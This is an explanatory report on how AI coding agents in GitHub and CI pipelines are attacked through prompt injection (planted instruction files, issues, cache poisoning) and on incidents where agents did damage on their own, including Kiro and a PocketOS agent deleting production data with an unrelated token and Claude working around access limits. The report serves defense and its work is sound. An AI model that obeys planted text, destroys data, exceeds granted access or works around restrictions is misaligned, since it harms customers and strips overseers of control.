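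Several developers objected that this was not a flaw in GitHub. The workflow's own permissions covered only the public repository. The researchers had created a separate credential that also covered private ones and given it to an agent that answers strangers, although GitHub's documentation advises limiting access to the repositories a workflow needs. The objection is fair on the question of blame. Noma, which sells protection for AI agents, also ran the test on its own repositories, and the leaked file was a two-line description of a test project. MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organizations use a similar credential in a similar workflow. Nobody seems to have counted those organizations.

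Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. As a remedy, Noma proposed a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register. MCP Directory found no code fix or public statement from GitHub either.

GitHub's system has settings that would interrupt the attack. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide written after GitLost, describes two. The first is a filter, on by default in public repositories, that hides content from authors the project has not approved, so the agent would not see a stranger's issue. A team that wants its agent to answer newcomers has to switch this filter off. The second setting limits which repositories the agent can read. If the team leaves it blank, the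 agent can read every repository its credential covers.

Limiting the agent to the public repository would have prevented the leak, but the agent could then no longer use private documentation to answer questions. Aident AI suggests splitting the work into stages, so that the stage that reads strangers' issues has no access to private repositories. The split can fail if that stage passes on a free-text summary, because planted instructions may survive in it. Passing on only choices from fixed lists, such as the affected component and the severity, would give an attacker far less opportunity to get instructions through.

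### Eleven attacks on real workflows

GitLost is a single attack on one workflow. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test, using a framework that creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real AI workflow, submits a malicious issue or pull request, and checks the result. The researchers tried eleven attacks on workflows for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the independent coding agent Cline. They ran each attack five times against each model they tried it on. The agents started automatically, without a maintainer's approval.

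The researchers used real workflows because simulations did not reliably predict which attacks would work. In a comparison of 69 cases, 14 attacks worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of three simulated test suites, predicted only four of those 14, and the other two predicted none. The simulations left out details of the machine that runs the job, such as an access token that a setup step leaves on the disk.

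Some agents in the study were not read-only, because they could run commands or held tokens with write access. But nearly all the attacks did harm through what the agent wrote or failed to write. The table counts an attack separately for each provider's workflow, and as successful if it worked on at least one model.

| What the attacker wanted | Tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reviewer overlook a planted flaw | 6 | 5 |
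| Obtain a credential | 10 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

#### Corrupted reviews

In the attacks on the reviewer's judgment, a pull request added a realistic security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret tokens. It also added a project instruction file, which teams use to tell a coding agent about their conventions. This file put that type of flaw outside the scope of the review. Claude wrote that the token comparisons were handled appropriately and raised only issues unrelated to security. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

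The attack works because the agent's software loads instruction files before the agent starts reading the change. The pipeline copies the pull request's files into the agent's workspace, and the software loads any instruction file it finds there as if the project's owner had written it. A stranger who submits a pull request can therefore write some of the agent's instructions for reviewing it.

The route an attack took to the model made a large difference. Earlier attacks on pipeline agents, such as PromptPwnd and Clinejection, went through issues and pull request descriptions. Leaving aside the attack on spending, six of the nine models in the study refused every attack that arrived by those routes. Seven of the nine fell for both attacks that arrived in an instruction file. When Isbarov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 reword two of the attacks ten times each, all the versions in instruction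 files still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the versions in descriptions still failed.

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their companies, resisted the instruction files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. Each model faced only two such attacks, so this is weak evidence of a trend, and a team can't assume that its next upgrade will solve the problem. These attacks are hard to resist because a project's real conventions arrive in the same kind of file, and an agent that ignored the file would be worse at its job.

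#### Leaked credentials

A stolen credential can undo the protection of read-only access. In the successful attacks, the agent found a token or key on the machine it was running on and included it in its public comment. The agent did not change any code, but anyone who read the comment could use the credential while it was valid. If the credential was a job token with the permissive default settings, the reader could write to the repository.

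An instruction to reveal the Gemini API key failed against all three Gemini models when the researchers put it in the pull request's description, but succeeded every time when they put it in an instruction file. For this workflow, however, they had changed the trigger so that outsiders' pull requests could access the repository's secrets. Google documents that option with a security warning, so the result applies to teams that chose the riskier setting.

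The successful attempt to list private repositories resembled GitLost. Anyone could trigger the Cline agent by mentioning it in a comment, and an issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request led the agent to publish the list. The attack worked on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, but failed on every Claude and Gemini model tested.

#### Wasted spending

Every workflow was vulnerable to the attack on spending, in which an outsider submits a pull request with the longest description GitHub allows and asks for a very long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, one such pull request cost the owner $1.11. A refusal still cost $0.32, because the model has to read the text before refusing. Isbarov and colleagues estimate that 100 of these pull requests would cost $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of pipeline time, if GitHub did not slow the attacker.

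For most companies that is a nuisance. A spending limit would contain it, but an attacker could then disable the agent by using up the limit. If the shop's reviewer and incident analyst shared one budget, a flood of pull requests in the afternoon could leave the on-call engineer without an analyst at 02:10. Separate budgets would prevent that.

### What each defense stops and what it costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave each defended agent five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a gap in the tests, to see how much useful work it could still do.

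| Defense | Attacks stopped, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | Everything |
| Don't leave the job's token on the disk | 3 | 5 | Corrupted reviews, the Gemini key, spending |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 4 | Corrupted reviews, spending |
| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, before the review | 6 | 4 | Both attacks in descriptions, spending |
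| Run only for trusted authors | 9 | 4 | Nothing in this test |
| Limit the agent to advice | 0 | 4 | Everything |
| Token, tool and file defenses together | 7 | 4 | One corrupted review, spending |
| Those three plus trusted authors | 9 | 3 | Nothing in this test |

Limiting the agent to advice stopped it from merging pull requests on its own, which is the protection teams usually want from a read-only agent. All nine attacks still reached their original targets, but the study did not require a merge for an attack to succeed. An attack on judgment succeeded when the review missed the flaw, and an attack on a credential succeeded when the credential appeared in a comment. The merge limit keeps a corrupted reviewer from putting bad code into the repository by itself, but it does not make the review more reliable.

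Keeping the token off the disk is the easiest choice, since it takes one line in the workflow file and blocked no useful work. Restricting tools stopped every credential theft in the test, but also blocked the one ordinary task that needed to run commands. It could not prevent corrupted reviews, because a reviewer can leave something out without using any tools.

Removing Markdown files stopped all the attacks that used instruction files, but this protection may not last. Gemini's software also loads custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's accepts custom tools written as code. The researchers did not test either route, but a filter that removes only Markdown would miss both. Each provider decides which files its agent trusts, so a team would have to update its filter whenever a provider adds a new type.

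The filter for trusted authors stopped as many attacks as all four defenses together and kept one more task, but every attack in the test came from an untrusted author, so the filter was almost certain to stop them. It would not stop a bad instruction file that someone had already merged. It also refuses to review outsiders' changes at all. That matters little to a company whose own developers write all its code, but an open-source project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' contributions would lose the service it installed the agent for. Such a project could use the three other defenses together, which left only the attack on spending and one attack on judgment. The attack on judgment came through the pull request's description and worked on three of the nine models, none of them the newest from its company.

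GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each outsider's run before the agent starts. Withholding approval stops any attack, but approving a run does not make it safer. To block an attack, the maintainer would have to notice the planted text first, which is hard if it is in a hidden comment or buried in a long file.

All these numbers come from a small test. With only five ordinary tasks, failing one counts as a 20 percent loss of usefulness, and a different five might change the ranking. An attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43 percent, and one that worked all five times could have a rate as low as 57 percent. The researchers reported the attacks to the companies before publishing, so some may no longer work, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Outside GitHub they tried only two attacks, both on Claude Code. The versions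 in instruction files also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. Theft through the description failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded all five times on Hugging Face, so the platform's settings can matter as much as the model.

A team therefore can't use the study to estimate how likely an attack is. But the exposure is probably common. In September 2026, a search of public code on GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. Some of these will have safer settings than the workflows in the study.

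### When someone acts on the report

If an analyst's credentials really are read-only and none leak, it cannot merge code, deploy a release or take down a service, whatever an attacker writes, but this protection ends when somebody else acts on its report.

Suppose text in a customer's delivery note leads the shop's analyst to blame the payment provider. The engineer reads the report at 02:20 and waits for the provider to fix a problem it doesn't have, while customers still cannot pay. A report that falsely blamed a healthy release could lead her to roll it back. In either case she would use her own judgment and credential, and the audit log would contain nothing unusual.

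A program that acts on the report is easier to exploit than a person, because it doesn't question what the report says. If a script merges every pull request that the AI reviewer marks as safe, an attacker who can corrupt the review can get code merged. The reviewer has no write access, but together with the script it forms an autonomous actor, and the team should assess the two as one system. Vercel's and Intercom's automatic approvals work this way. They handle changes from the companies' own developers, which keeps most strangers out, but outside text can still reach the reviewer through a library or a copied bug report.

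Isbarov and colleagues recommend that projects that must accept outside contributions either have a person review changes the AI approved or limit the agent to advice. Either measure helps only if the person examines the code. A reviewer who skims the code because the agent reported "no security issues found" can miss the same problems that the attacker's instruction file caused the agent to ignore.

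The agent's warnings are more reliable than its clean reviews, because an attacker who wants to get bad code merged needs the agent to report nothing. A warning that points to a particular line is also quick to check. When a stranger submits a pull request, the shop can start with the agent's warnings and still review the change as carefully as if the agent had found nothing.

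## What an attacker gains when the agent can write

If a misled agent has write access, the harm it can do depends on which writes it can make.

### From a comment to a rollback

Suppose that planted text has fooled the shop's agent and no approval gate stands in its way.

| Permission | What the misled agent could do | Who suffers | What the team can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Publish private data or a false all-clear | People named in the data, and reviewers who trust the comment | It can delete the comment, but not copies of it |
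| Push to a branch | Add hostile code, which runs if the pipeline tests every branch | The team, if the test job holds secrets | It can delete the branch and must replace the secrets |
| Merge | Put the code into the main branch | Everyone who builds from that branch | It can revert the merge easily until the code is live |
| Edit workflow files | Remove an approval gate or copy secrets out of a job | The team, and the users of every later release | It can restore the file, but must recheck everything built since |
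| Publish a package | Release a malicious version under the project's name | Strangers who install it | It can withdraw the version, but not remove it from their machines |
| Deploy | Run hostile code with access to production | The shop's customers | It can restore the old version in minutes, but not recover stolen data |
| Roll back | Bring back a version with a known security hole | The shop's customers | It can redeploy the fix, but not recover data stolen in between |

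The order is only a rough guide to severity, because one permission often brings others. For example, an agent that can merge code can also deploy it if merged code goes live automatically. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls this privilege amplification. An agent may run in a locked-down container and still be able to start pipeline jobs that hold production credentials.

Even a rollback, which looks like the safest of the larger writes, can help an attacker. It can only install code that the team once approved, but the team may since have learned that the code is unsafe. Suppose last week's checkout release closed a hole that let one customer read another's saved addresses. An attacker who knows about the hole, perhaps because the maintainers of an open-source library announced the fix, can get it reopened without writing any malicious code. They only need to convince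 the agent that the new release is failing, for instance through text that ends up in the error log, and the agent will restore the old version. Checks on the code wouldn't catch this, because the old version still has its original tests, approvals and signature.

A policy that allows any rehearsed rollback with an unchanged data format would allow this one. The shop could have the pipeline check its own records for a security fix between the two versions and, if there is one, require the agent to ask an engineer first. Some outages would then last longer while the engineer decides whether failing payments are worse than a reopened vulnerability.

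### How the threat changes

When an agent can write, an attacker no longer has to deceive a person. The agent may immediately act on text the attacker has planted, at a time when nobody is watching. The audit log then shows an authorized account taking a permitted action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorized.

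The people harmed may also have no connection with the team. When the shop's checkout fails, the shop can contact its customers, but a software package goes to strangers, many of whom install new versions automatically. Their pipelines also hold credentials. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes malware that collects credentials from each victim and uses them to spread to hundreds of open-source projects.

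Finally, an attack can persist after the agent is switched off. If an attacker tricks an agent into removing the approval gate for production, or adding a job that copies out secrets, every later release goes through the altered pipeline, even when each code change is legitimate. Attackers already value this kind of control over the pipeline. *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Socket counted more than 500 GitHub accounts that had been adding workflow files that steal credentials since October 7. An outsider who tricks an agent that can edit workflow files could do the same without a stolen account.

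### Clinejection

The best-documented case began at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent that had recently reached five million installs. On December 21, 2025, Cline added a GitHub workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue and wrote a first response. The agent was only supposed to sort bug reports, but anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

Accounts of the case differ on how much power the agent had. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan writes that it ran with broad privileges. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes limited privileges, with a token that could read but not change the code, and could write to issues. Both are right, because the token was limited but the agent could run any command on the machine that hosted its job. An outsider who steered the agent could therefore run commands there too.

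An attacker could get from that machine to Cline's users through a cache, where pipeline jobs keep downloaded files for later jobs to reuse. The sorting job shared its cache with a job that published a preview version of Cline every night. A program in the sorting job could replace files that the nightly job would load, and so run its own code in the job that held the publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish production releases, because the registries tied them to the publisher or the package and did not distinguish previews from finished versions. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but a thief with the credentials could publish from any computer without that approval.

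Khan demonstrated only the first part of this, using a copy of Cline's repository so that he did not attack Cline itself. He ran the agent with his own key for the model and planted instructions in an issue title. The agent ran his code in every test. He worked out the rest from Cline's workflow files and from cache attacks he had carried out for other disclosures.

Someone other than Khan apparently exploited the flaw. Khan reported it on January 1, 2026, got no answer to several messages, and published his findings on February 9. By then he had found that Cline's nightly release jobs had failed oddly from January 31 to February 3, in a pattern typical of his own publicly available cache-tampering tool. The intruder probably got in through the issue-sorting agent, but neither account proves it.

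Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of the publication and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. Its management page showed no active tokens, so the mistake went unnoticed, even though an anonymous emailer told Khan on February 10 that the stolen credentials still worked.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added installation step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that Cline's users had not asked for. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* gives StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time and reports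 that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. The number of people affected is unknown and may well be lower than the number of downloads, since automated builds also download packages and one person can do so several times. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

The damage was small only because of what the intruder chose to publish. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same 4,000 downloads. The token still worked eight days after Cline had removed the agent. So a team that discovers such an attack has to replace every credential the agent's job could have reached, including those it could reach only through another job, and then test that the old ones no longer work.

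### How common the pattern is

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) had already described Cline's mistake of using a workflow that feeds a stranger's text to an agent with powerful tools and credentials. Daelman's employer, the security company Aikido, found the same problem at five or more Fortune 500 companies. Aikido sells a scanner for such problems and does not say how many companies it examined, so we can't infer much about the overall rate from this finding.

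Google's own Gemini CLI was one of the affected projects. Its issue-sorting agent had a GitHub token that could write to code, issues and pull requests, a key for the model, and a Google Cloud token. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido planted text that made the agent put secrets into the body of an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Claude Code and Codex are safer by default because their GitHub actions run only for people who can already write to the repository. A team can turn that protection off with one setting, which Daelman calls "extremely dangerous" for Claude Code. Cline's workflow, added the same month, used that setting.

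Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a broader count in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They traced how outsiders' text moved through 13,392 workflows that call an AI model, and judged 496 (3.7 percent) exploitable. In 391 of these, an attacker could influence a write or another request to GitHub, and in 307 an attacker could influence the running of commands or tools. These findings come from reading the workflows rather than attacking them, and some of the repositories were tiny.

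In 419 of the 496 cases, the danger came from a later script that used the model's answer, so taking tools away from the agent would not fix these workflows. The team also has to make the script accept only valid answers, such as a label from a fixed list.

More recent data suggest that teams have become careful about who can start an agent but less so about what it can do. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,265 agent workflows that were in active repositories in early October. Of those that start from an issue or comment, 85 percent restrict who can trigger them, but only 19 percent specify the job token's permissions. The others get the repository's default, which in an older project may include write access. Restricting who can start the agent also protects less than it appears to, because a trusted maintainer can start it on a stranger's issue.

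Large companies still make the mistake. In November 2026, Worty and Madder reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that, starting from an issue-labeling agent, they had gained control over the publishing of OpenAI's Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. Wang and colleagues had already reported a weakness in the same labeling workflow, and OpenAI had acknowledged it.

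### Defenses that hold when the model is fooled

A better model or a filter for suspicious text makes these attacks harder, but a team shouldn't depend on either. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and similar attacks. Attackers who could adapt got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, and human testers defeated all 12. The measures below are designed for an agent that an attacker already controls.

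#### Separate machines

An agent should run on its own machine, called a runner, which the pipeline discards after the job. A hijacked agent then cannot read a deployment step's secrets from the machine's memory or disk, or leave a program behind for the next job. But this would not have protected Cline. Its sorting job already ran in a temporary environment, separate from the release job, but the two jobs shared a cache.

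#### Separate caches

The safest rule is that a job with publishing or deployment credentials never loads files from a cache that less trusted jobs can change. Cline has since stopped using caches in any job that holds these credentials. Builds are slower without a cache, but Khan argues that the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes.

GitHub closed the most direct route in June. Under the change announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can start may read the main branch's cache but not write to it, which would have blocked the route through Cline's cache. Scheduled jobs keep write access because an outsider cannot start them. If the shop ran an agent every night to summarize the day's bug reports, GitHub would treat the job as trusted, although strangers had written most of what the agent read. trackr.live's *A Fork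 PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* identifies this gap and adds that GitHub documents no audit-log entry for cache writes, so a team that checks the audit log first may find no trace of the tampering there. The shop could make its nightly agent read-only with a GitHub setting that now limits cache access for each workflow or job.

#### Short-lived credentials

Ose and Steindler think the most effective single step against these attacks is to remove long-lived credentials from the pipeline. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts a token that identifies a single workflow run, so the team has no permanent publishing key to store. If Cline had used trusted publishing for npm, a token stolen in early February would have been useless on the 17th, and deleting the wrong token would not have mattered. Cline has since adopted it.

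Short-lived credentials limit when a thief can use them, but not what an attacker can do while the job is running. Malicious code that gets into the release job can still publish packages that look genuine. Trusted publishing can attach provenance, a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced a package. In the case trackr.live describes, a poisoned build published versions of 42 packages with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance. The record correctly showed that the official pipeline had built the package, but it could not show whether anyone had tampered with the pipeline.

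Credentials should also be narrow. Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly previews under a separate name, with an account that cannot touch production releases. An attacker who broke into the nightly job could then have harmed only the people who test previews.

#### An approval outside the pipeline

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication step. The pipeline never has a credential that can complete the release. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that an attacker would have to compromise both the workflow and the maintainer's separate login. But teams have to opt in, and approving a preview every night can cause approval fatigue.

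People who install packages can protect themselves by waiting to update. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary new version, but still proposes security fixes immediately. The bad Cline release was current for only eight hours, so a project that relied on Dependabot with this delay would have skipped it.

### The Rule of Two

All these measures take away something that a hijacked agent could reach. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a test that a team can apply before it builds anything. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

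- It processes text that an outsider could have written.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. Meta requires that it be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft, to agents that can also do damage by changing things.

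If an agent could roll back the shop's checkout service without approval and also read the error logs, it would have all three properties, because customers can put text into the logs. The shop could have the engineer approve each rollback, or it could withhold the logs and let the agent act only on numbers the pipeline measures, such as the error rate and the time of the last release. Withholding the logs would stop an attacker from planting text for the agent to read, but the attacker might still be able to cause errors on purpose. The agent would also lose the evidence that makes it better than a fixed rule, so the shop might as well use one.

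Willison called the rule the best practical advice available while no defense against injection is reliable. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which marked it as safe for an agent to both read outsiders' text and change things. Even with no access to anything private, such an agent could wreck a public project's issue list on a stranger's instructions. The rule's developers accepted the point, revised the diagram and described the rule as a minimum bar against the most severe attacks.

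The rule is also hard to apply in practice, as the Cline case shows. A team that looked only at the sorting agent's token would have seen that it read strangers' text and could write to issues, but had no access to the release system. With only two of the three properties, the agent would have passed. But it could also reach the release system through a cache, which nobody had thought of as access. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the team's knowledge of what the agent can reach. Tracing that through every job that shares files, credentials or triggers with the agent's own takes far longer than checking its token.

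Supervision can fail too. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted command. Removing one of the three properties is therefore safer where the work allows it.

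## Damage by agents with write access when no one attacks

An agent with write access can also cause serious damage without an attacker, while doing an ordinary task for its owner. The Rule of Two offers little help because it guards against planted text. An agent that reads only its own team's files can reach and change production and still have only two of the rule's three properties.

### The Cost Explorer outage

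In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud what they are spending, failed in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times published an account of the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's summary of that account, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro concluded that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

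Deleting and recreating a test environment is a sensible way to repair it, because a script can rebuild it and no customer depends on it. Doing the same in production leaves customers without the service until the rebuild finishes.

Kiro was using the permissions of the engineer who ran it. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, but human error had given this engineer more access than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that peer review was not mandatory at the time.

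In its public statement, Amazon instead blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. Engadget quotes the company as saying that Kiro by default requests authorization before any action, and that the problem was user access, not AI autonomy.

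These accounts mostly disagree about what to call the cause, since an agent may have chosen the deletion and a badly configured role may have allowed it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. AWS has an internal report on the incident but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The exact task and role therefore remain unknown.

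Amazon cites broad permissions, which explain why the deletion was possible but not why nobody stopped it. If Kiro asks for approval by default, either someone approved the deletion or someone had turned that step off. A senior AWS employee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, said the engineers "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention," which suggests that nobody was asked.

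### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual action. This is right about permissions, because a role that permits deletion permits it for an engineer, a script or an agent. A far more serious 15-hour outage that October also supports the point, since Amazon blamed it on a bug in ordinary automation software.

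The argument shows that other tools could have caused the outage, but not how likely each was to do so. A script deletes an environment if its author included that step or made a mistake in the code, and a reviewer has a chance to find either before the script runs. An engineer can choose to delete a production environment, but would usually know that customers were using it. An agent makes that choice while running, so no one can review it beforehand unless the agent has to stop and ask.

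An agent may also use a permission far more often than an engineer would. Suppose an engineer makes five production changes each working day, and one change in 100,000 is a destructive mistake. Over 250 working days a year, the engineer would make such a mistake about once every 80 years on average. An agent with the same error rate that made 200 changes a day would make one about every two years. These numbers are invented, but they show why an excessive permission that was tolerable for years can become dangerous even if the agent is as careful as the engineer. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro.

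Companies often give experienced engineers more access than their daily work requires, partly because they trust the engineers not to use it. An agent running under an engineer's role gets the same access, even though it hasn't earned that trust. A role configured correctly for a senior engineer may still be far too broad for an agent, so correcting one misconfigured role would not solve the problem.

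Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which would help whether the next mistake comes from a person or an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production anyway. So Amazon is right that the best protection isn't specific to AI, but the choice of tool still matters.

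The same dispute came up again in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout and other pages for six hours. An internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents. According to Fortune, Amazon has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error whose effects Amazon's systems let spread too far. Changes made with AI assistance may still have gone through a human engineer, so these incidents are weaker evidence about agents that act alone.

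### The PocketOS deletion

The second incident is better documented because both the customer and the hosting provider published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that PocketOS uses for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

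The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent a single request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume, a production one, in nine seconds.

Cursor's rules and PocketOS's rules for the project both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Nothing outside the model enforced those rules on requests to Railway.

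When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, and the press repeated it widely, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because the model wrote it after the event in response to a question that invited an admission. The explanation is plausible, but it isn't needed to establish what the agent did, because the request itself is on record.

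#### Which credential the agent used

Crane writes that he created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete a database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab describes it as an account-scoped token, the broadest of the four kinds of access Railway offers. Both descriptions can be true, because Crane is describing why he created the token and Abdelwahab is describing what it could access.

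Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS had a safer option. Crane says that every Railway token had full power and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one project, or even one environment within it, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

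A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, the token had to work in production, and even a token limited to production could have reached the production database. It would also have needed a limit on operations, so that it could change domains but not delete storage. The only option on Abdelwahab's list with such fine-grained permissions is for outside apps that act on a customer's behalf.

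#### The missing gate

Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through the web dashboard 48 hours to undo it. The API deleted volumes immediately, because scripts had always depended on it to carry out their requests. The agent used the API, so the 48-hour window did not apply.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. A prompt to type the volume's name might stop a distracted person, but an agent can type the name too. A message to the owner's phone would meet the requirement. AWS's DevOps Agent goes further and will not delete databases even if an operator approves.

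#### Harm and recovery

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's regular backups disappeared along with the database. Crane says this happened because Railway stored them in the same volume. Abdelwahab says the deletion also affected the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS had all its data back. Accounts of permanent data loss conflict with this statement.

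Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups.

#### Amazon's argument again

The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Claude didn't go rogue. Permissions did* argues, much as Amazon does, that an inexperienced intern or a tired developer pasting a command could have caused the same loss at PocketOS.

The argument is easier to test in this case because the steps are known. To do the same damage, a developer would have had to decide that deleting a volume was a good way to fix a credential problem in staging, search unrelated files for a token that worked, and use it without asking a colleague what it was for. A tired person might do any one of these things, but is much less likely to do all three. The token had been dangerous since Crane created it, but it did no harm until an agent searched for a working token and used this one.

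Abdelwahab, whose company had reason to share the blame, also thinks agents differ from people. He says an agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift, and may not recognize that a business depends on a volume. He adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. He offers no measurements, but his description fits what happened at PocketOS.

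The Alliance is still right that permissions are the best place to intervene, because a company can remove a token from a file but cannot correct the model's judgment.

### Working around a restriction

The PocketOS agent could have stopped at the credential mismatch, but it looked for another way to finish the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behavior by Claude. It sometimes worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and sometimes got around limits in its web-fetching tool.

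Some of these cases involved US government websites, but Anthropic says that those it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. These examples cannot establish how often agents do this, but they show that the behavior isn't limited to Cursor or PocketOS. Anthropic also has little reason to exaggerate faults in its own model.

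Blocking one way for an agent to reach production therefore does not guarantee that it can't get there another way. If a team removes the deployment tool from its agent but leaves a deployment token on the same machine, the agent may find the token and use it to deploy. The limit has to apply to the production service itself, however a request reaches it.

### Patterns in 188 cases

The security company Cyera has collected many more incidents like these two. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organization with no outside attacker.

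| Kind of case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or bypassed access limits | 59 | An agent set up a cloud project and billing that its user had not authorized |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | An agent displayed keys from a developer's files |
| Deleted data, code or cloud resources | 65 | An agent erased much of a user's hard drive during 40 minutes without supervision |
| Services taken offline | 30 | Robotaxis stopped and stranded their passengers |
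| Money lost or wasted | 19 | An agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $4,200 in three hours |
| Errors that nobody noticed at first | 23 | False test passes hid broken code |

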